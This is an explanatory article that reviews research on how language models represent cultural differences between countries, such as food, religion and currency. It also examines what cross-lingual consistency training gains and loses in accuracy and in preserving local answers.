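In an example with four countries, similarity is 1 for two countries with identical answers and 0 for two with nothing in common. If all four give identical answers, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 1. If the countries form two identical pairs that have nothing in common with each other, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 2. If no two countries have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective rank is 4.

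The other score, the spectral gap ratio, measures how far countries share a single pattern. MBZUAI describes it as high when all countries look alike and low when each goes its own way. A simple version that behaves like this is

gap ratio = (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues. It is 1 when all four countries are alike, and 0 when they form two equal pairs or are all different.

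The two scores divide domains into four types. The table gives the study's example of each type, with an invented case of four countries to show how the scores work.

| Domain | Pattern across countries | Four-country case | Effective rank | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Much the same everywhere | The same answers in all four | 1 | 1 |
| Religion | A few separate blocs | Two Christian and two Muslim countries | 2 | 0 |
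| Currency | Each country has its own | Four different currencies | 4 | 0 |
| Food | Global staples and local dishes | Half the probability on rice and half on a local dish | 2.9 | 0.8 |

In the food case, every pair of countries has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The rice they share raises the gap ratio, and the local dishes raise the effective rank.

### What people expected and what the models did

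To get a human standard, the researchers recruited 80 people online, five from each of 16 world regions. The participants ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary from country to country. They ranked house numbers and convenience foods among the least variable, and currency and national dishes among the most.

The models treated food like currency, as a domain with many patterns and little in common between countries. The MBZUAI researchers conclude that models learn national foods as separate, stereotyped labels and miss the ingredients and regional habits that cuisines share. They attribute the food result to all eight models, but also report that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, always treated countries as alike. These statements conflict if GPT-2 was one of the eight, so the food result is more certain for the newer models.

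The participants seem to have agreed with the models about national dishes, which they also placed near currency. They disagreed more clearly about convenience foods, which they expected to be similar everywhere. We can't tell from the ranking whether people see food and currency as different types of domain. Both vary a great deal, and the difference between them is whether countries also have something in common, which the participants did not rate.

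The method may make food look like currency because it compares the names of foods rather than their ingredients. Polish pierogi and Ukrainian varenyky are very similar dumplings, but if a model gives each country its own word, the table shows no similarity. This can happen even if the model could describe the resemblance accurately.

A model's confidence also affects the similarity scores. Suppose it gives rice 60 per cent and bread 40 per cent for one country, and the reverse for another. The cosine similarity is 0.92. If greater confidence changes the splits to 95 and 5 per cent, the similarity falls to 0.10, although each country's foods are still ranked in the same order. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often increases confidence. That could be one reason why the newer models' similarity scores for food were so low. GPT-2 did not have this training, and if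 it spread its probability over many answers regardless of the country, all countries would look alike.

### Model size

An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama matched the human ranking best, ahead of the 70-billion version. Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters scored about the same. The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models stop improving on this measure at about 2 billion parameters, whereas larger models usually do better on tests of factual knowledge.

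Two comparisons within model families are weak evidence for a general plateau. With only nine domains, small differences between models may also be due to chance, because the rank correlation between two random orderings of nine items has a standard deviation of 0.35. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none had more than 70 billion parameters. The leading closed models are far more capable and could give different results.

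### The recipe test

The researchers also tested whether their measure predicts how well a model can help someone from an unfamiliar culture. Ten volunteers gave information about their breakfasts, and GPT-4o simulated users based on these volunteers. In a total of 1,200 conversations, six models recommended recipes to the simulated users. An automated judge scored how well each recipe suited the user and how much the model did to understand the user first.

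The Llama models, which had scored well on the maps of countries, asked better questions and recommended more suitable recipes. Gemma did less well, although it is strong on older tests of facts. Aya, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved only when the researchers prompted it to ask about the user's background. According to *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, the spectral measure predicted performance better than existing measures.

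This conclusion depends on only six models, however many conversations each had. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Llama and Gemma also differ in many other ways. Llama may ask more questions whether or not a conversation involves culture.

Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model had taken part, and their ranking of the models was similar to the judge's. But they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, with many clichés and minor variations on a single dish, so even the best model in the test could be a poor source of recipes.

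The repetition may have little to do with cultural knowledge, since models also repeat themselves on other requests, such as by comparing time to a river. Recipes from people would help show how much variety to expect. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a different task, adapting recipes to other countries, by measuring how far models' and people's versions depart from the original.

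### Cuisines with a shared history

Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found in *The Anthropology of Food* that models do treat some cuisines as related. They asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) two questions about food in 170 countries: what people usually eat, and what they can buy in shops near their home or work. The prompt told the model to name only one food. To score the similarity of two countries, the researchers multiplied the countries' probabilities for each of about 3,500 foods and added up the results.

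They then linked two countries only if each was among the other's ten most similar countries. A program searched for groups with many links within them and few between them, and found 10 or 11 groups for each combination of model and question. The researchers left out the weakest tenth of the links when drawing the networks, and 91 to 95 per cent of the remaining links were within a group.

Many of the groups follow colonial history. In Llama's answers about nearby shops, Spain is grouped with most of Latin America, Portugal with Brazil, Angola and Mozambique, and the Netherlands with Aruba, Curaçao and Suriname. Pairs of countries on the same continent were more likely to be in the same group if they had a common coloniser, with odds ratios between 2.6 and 3.7. For example, if 20 per cent of pairs without a common coloniser were in the same group, an odds ratio of 3.4 would mean that 46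 per cent of pairs with one were.

Comparing countries on the same continent removes only part of the effect of geography. For example, many former French colonies in West Africa are close together and grow similar crops. The pairs of countries are also not independent, so the statistical test probably overstates how certain the association is.

Some groups are hard to explain by food. Llama's answers group Haiti, Madagascar and New Caledonia with France, but also with Finland and Estonia. The model may associate the first three with France because they often appear together in its training text. Riabi and colleagues accept that some patterns may come from the training data. They describe Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia as fragmented, but in their list for Llama, all three are in one small group, separate from the other Arab countries.

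Riabi and colleagues conclude from the few links between groups that models underestimate how far dishes have spread around the world. Delivery companies report that pizza is among the most popular orders in Australia, India and the United Arab Emirates, as are naan and butter chicken in Canada.

However, the method would not detect a dish that is popular everywhere. If pizza had the same probability in every country, it would add the same amount to every similarity score and leave each country's ten nearest neighbours unchanged. Each country also has at most ten links, and the average group has about 16 members, so all of a country's links can fall within its own group.

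### Whether the two food results conflict

A single table of similarities could produce both studies' results, even though they seem to disagree about whether models treat related cuisines as alike. Both studies used answer probabilities, which Riabi and colleagues call internal representations, but summarised them differently. The spectral scores depend on how similar countries are, while the food groups depend mainly on which countries are most similar to each other, even if the similarity is slight.

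In a hypothetical set of ten regions with 17 countries each, two countries have a similarity of 0.02 if they are in the same region and 0.001 if they are not. The effective rank is 169.5 out of a possible 170 and the simple gap ratio is 0.12, so by these measures food looks like currency. Yet each country's ten nearest neighbours are all in its own region, and a clustering algorithm would find the ten regions.

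The ICML researchers expect food to have a high gap ratio, which requires foods that many countries share. Making the regions more distinct would not produce this, because separate blocs have a low gap ratio, as religion does. Both results would make sense if models recognised neighbouring cuisines but gave too little weight to foods that are common worldwide. The groups in *The Anthropology of Food* are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that models learn each cuisine as an unrelated label.

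Models also represent some relationships between countries in domains other than food. *The Culture Within* compared distances between countries in three models' hidden states with distances in the World Values Survey, for the 43 countries the survey covered. Countries with similar survey answers tended to be close together in the models too, with correlations of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.52.

Models exaggerate the differences between countries in some domains but understate them in others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports that models' estimates of how people rate everyday behaviour made societies look too similar. The answer format may explain some of the contrast with food. A model that is unsure about a rating can choose a number near the middle of the scale for every country, which makes countries look alike. A model that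 has to name one food from a list of thousands may choose a different famous dish for each country.

### Prompt language and real diets

The ICML study used only English prompts. MBZUAI notes that the structures it aims to measure should not depend on language, but the foods that models mention change considerably with the prompt language. Riabi and colleagues also cite research in which Russian prompts led models to associate too many dishes with Russian cuisine. Asking the same questions in Arabic or Russian would show whether the map of countries changes too.

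The human ranking is also an indirect standard, because it records what people expect rather than what anyone eats. Few people know much about the food of 170 countries. For currency and religion, researchers could calculate the real scores from public records. For food, they could use the United Nations' estimates of how much rice, wheat, meat and other basic foods each country has available. These estimates don't cover dishes, but they would show whether countries that a model treats as unrelated eat many of the same foods.

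## Training models to agree across languages, and what it costs

Training a model to raise its consensus score, then checking what else has changed, can show how useful a higher score is. Resck and colleagues did this with the three models whose answers they had compared in eight languages.

Their method, C-3PO, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. C-3PO takes the preferred answers from the model itself, although people often choose them in this kind of training.

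### A vote among eight languages

The model first answers BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, with the country names removed, in all eight languages. The option it picks in the most languages becomes the preferred answer, unless there is a tie. That option doesn't need a majority, since three languages are enough if the other five split 2, 2 and 1. In languages where the model picked a different option, that option becomes the rejected answer. If the model already picked the preferred answer, the program chooses one of the other options at random to be the rejected answer.

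The model's English answers win the vote more often than its Greek ones, so training on every question would mostly correct its Greek answers. To reduce this imbalance, the team dropped some of the questions on which the languages disagreed. For Llama, this left 222 to 273 corrections in each language. The corrections were less evenly spread for Qwen, with 278 in Spanish and 502 in Greek.

The table shows each model's scores before and after training. The nationality scores are the share of answers that matched the stated country, and the last two rows use BLEnD's original questions, which name a country.

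| Measure | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, multiple choice | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.581 → 0.658 |
| Kappa, open questions | 0.069 → 0.079 | 0.111 → 0.140 | 0.237 → 0.283 |
| Match to stated nationality | 42.4% → 43.2% | 49.9% → 43.1% | 58.4% → 55.9% |
| Accuracy, the eight training countries | 62.7% → 62.4% | 69.8% → 62.0% | 72.7% → 71.1% |
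| Accuracy, other places | 59.5% → 59.8% | 62.2% → 56.7% | 65.7% → 63.3% |

On multiple-choice questions, kappa rose by 0.07 to 0.10. Resck and colleagues found that it also rose on open questions in 29 of 30 comparisons, although the models had trained only on multiple choice. Twelve of these gains were statistically significant. But the comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same 79 questions for overlapping groups of languages. Across all eight languages, with no nationality stated, only Gemma's gain was significant.

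### What Llama lost

Agreement rose in all three models, but none became clearly more accurate. Llama's match to the stated nationality fell by 6.8 percentage points, and its accuracy on BLEnD fell by 7.8 points for the countries in the training data and 5.5 points for the others.

Resck and colleagues suggest two reasons. Llama's answers had drifted most towards the country of the prompt language, so the training had more to override, and Llama officially supports only two of the eight languages. A third possibility is that the training made Llama worse at following the answer format, which would produce unusable answers that can't be correct. The share of questions with an unusable answer in at least one language appears to have risen from 3 to 12 per cent.

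A soft vote recovered most of the loss. It adds up the probabilities the model gives each option across languages, rather than counting only the top choice in each language. For example, the model might prefer toast to biscuits by 50 per cent to 45 in three languages, and biscuits to toast by 95 per cent to 5 in two others. Biscuits would lose the ordinary vote by three to two but win the soft vote by 3.25 to 1.6.

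The full version also gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident, uses the model's second choice as the rejected answer, and skips questions where the top two options are close. With this version, Llama's match to the stated nationality was 48.2 per cent, and its accuracy was 67.9 per cent for the training countries and 60.3 per cent for other countries. Its consistency did not differ significantly from its level under C-3PO. The team did not test which change was responsible for these results.

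The vote could also spread American answers to every language. The share of American answers was 2.2 to 4.1 points higher among the preferred answers than among the untrained models' answers. The two shares come from different sets of questions, which may explain part of the gap. After training, the share of American answers among the models' answers had changed by only about 1 point, rising in Qwen and Llama and falling in Gemma.

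### Trusting the more consistent language

C-3PO gives every language one vote. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) instead compared English with one local language at a time and trusted whichever gave more consistent answers.

The researchers had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write questions about the places in BLEnD and answer each one several times in both languages. They then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were within each language. From the language with the higher average similarity, they chose the answer most like the rest as the reference and translated it into the other language with Google Translate. They trained the model in that other language on its original answer, its critique of that answer, and the translated reference as the correction.

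Across BLEnD's 16 places, the average score in English rose from 53.56 to 58.93, a gain of 5.37 points, although the paper's text gives 5.03. The average in the local languages rose only from 45.72 to 45.87, and that rise comes from counting English as the local language of Britain and the United States. Without those two countries, the average fell from 40.7 to 40.5.

Scores in the local language fell for nine of the other 14 places. West Java's score in Sundanese fell from 28.6 to 25.1, and Ethiopia's in Amharic from 4.2 to 1.7. Across the 14 places, the gap between English and the local languages widened from 9 points to 15, even though the method was meant to share knowledge between languages.

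Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in lower-resource languages to a lack of training examples. Of the 5,007 examples about particular places, Assam and West Java had one each. But China had 883, and its score in Chinese still fell from 60.1 to 55.7.

Consistency did help the team select better answers for English. When the team chose the reference answers at random, the English average rose only to 55.86, so choosing by consistency accounts for about 3 points of the 5.4-point gain. The team attributes the rest to training the model on critiques.

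### When consistency is a sign of correctness

Training a model to match its answers in the more consistent language can spread a stereotype. If a model answered "seblak" to every food question about West Java when asked in Sundanese, but gave varied answers in English, this training would teach it to answer "seblak" in English too.

Tests on questions with answer keys show that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which 53 participants in a graduate course collected by asking each question 50 times. The correlation between how often a model gave its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, the largest version gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases,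 and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases.

Step-by-step reasoning may make agreement less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

Asking a model a question in several languages can reveal more than repeating it in one. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) counted a question as solved if any of a model's answers was right. The score soon levelled off when all the answers came from one language, but kept rising as the researchers added languages. The right answer was therefore often among the model's answers, but someone still had to identify it.

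A majority vote is not a reliable way to choose answers for training. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the answers that CALM, an earlier voting method, had selected for training. Only 39 to 60 per cent were correct, depending on the model and the set of questions.

### Whether consistency training erases cultural differences

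Qi and colleagues compared four ways of making models more consistent across languages, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on questions that should have the same answer in every language, such as exam questions. They then tested whether the models could still give different answers to questions where the answer should depend on the language. For example, the usual answer to "Should I leave a tip in a restaurant?" is yes in English and no in Japanese.

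They measured consistency by comparing how a model ranked the possible answers in two languages:

RankC = Σⱼ wⱼ × (answers shared by the two top-j lists / j)

The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and shrink by a factor of about 2.7 with each step down the ranking, so first place matters most. With four options, swapping the second and third lowers the score from 1 to 0.88, and swapping the first and second lowers it to 0.36.

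Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) was the most reliable method. It raised the score in every test, by 7 to 20 points when the models trained on all the languages together. CALM raised it by 2.4 points at most. DCO comes from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), so the comparison's lead author also helped to develop the method.

DCO needs neither a vote nor an answer key. If p is the original model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and x′ and y′ are their translations, the training aims for

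new probability of y ∝ p(y | x) × p(y′ | x′)^β

where β sets how strongly the other language counts. Suppose a model answers a question about children's snacks with toast 70 per cent of the time in English and 40 per cent in Greek, and otherwise with biscuits. With β set to 1, the products are 0.28 for toast and 0.18 for biscuits, so the target is 61 per cent toast in both languages. This kind of compromise is useful for a historical date, but here it would remove the Greek preference for biscuits.

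Training on questions with universal answers did little harm on GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about local customs such as what time of day people usually shower. DCO's effect on accuracy was mixed, and the largest reported drop was 2.6 points. On just the questions whose right answers differ between languages, DCO changed a Qwen model's accuracy by less than 2 points in English, Chinese and Persian. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because the Persian comparison had only 60 such questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

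On open BLEnD questions with the country removed, DCO made answers in different languages more similar in nearly every test. Accuracy outside English fell in six of nine combinations of model and training data. Four of the drops were about half a point or less, but Gemma 3 lost 2.2 points after one kind of training and 4.3 after another.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models already represent culture-dependent questions differently from universal ones, so training on one kind has little effect on the other. But the training also transferred poorly between different sets of universal questions. It may have had a limited effect on cultural knowledge simply because it changed little beyond the kind of question it used.

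Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, had earlier found a more consistent drawback. They tried four training methods, most of which used translated conversations rather than quiz questions, on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. All four raised average accuracy on general knowledge by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered it by up to 3.4 points on BLEnD questions with the country removed. After training, the model also chose American or British answers more often when the prompt was in a language other than English. Their example of the danger is a model that gives 911 as the emergency number in every language.

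Some of the lost knowledge was still in the model. When Han and colleagues used Veselovsky and colleagues' method to adjust one trained model's hidden states, its BLEnD accuracy rose from 46.9 to 48.1 per cent. The models trained with the strongest methods responded less and did not fully recover.

### The case for and against raising consensus

The main argument for consistency is fairness. Someone who has told a model that she is Mexican should not get a different picture of everyday life when she switches from Spanish to English. She also should not get worse advice because of the language she uses. Jain and Chopra found that this happened to people who asked in Hindi, Swahili or Hebrew.

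Treating one language's answer as the standard can also be unfair. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* describes a health chatbot for Indian women that lost marks on a benchmark because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. In the paper's survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, anthropologists preferred answers adapted to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The paper found no study that had tested which approach serves users better.

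Resck and colleagues warn that consistency training could suppress legitimate differences, for instance if a developer replaced the vote with one culture's answers. They recommend using it only when a stated nationality makes clear which culture the answers should reflect, and checking before release which countries' answers the model favours.

C-3PO's training does not meet the first condition. Its questions did not name a country or state a nationality, so the models learned to give the same answer across languages even where adapting to the prompt language may be appropriate. Stating a nationality during training and using that country's answers as the preferred ones would address the original problem more directly.

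The recommended check could also miss a loss of local answers if it combined results from all prompt languages, as the published country totals do. If Greek prompts produced fewer Greek answers and English prompts produced correspondingly more, the total for Greece would stay the same. Checking each prompt language separately would reveal the change.
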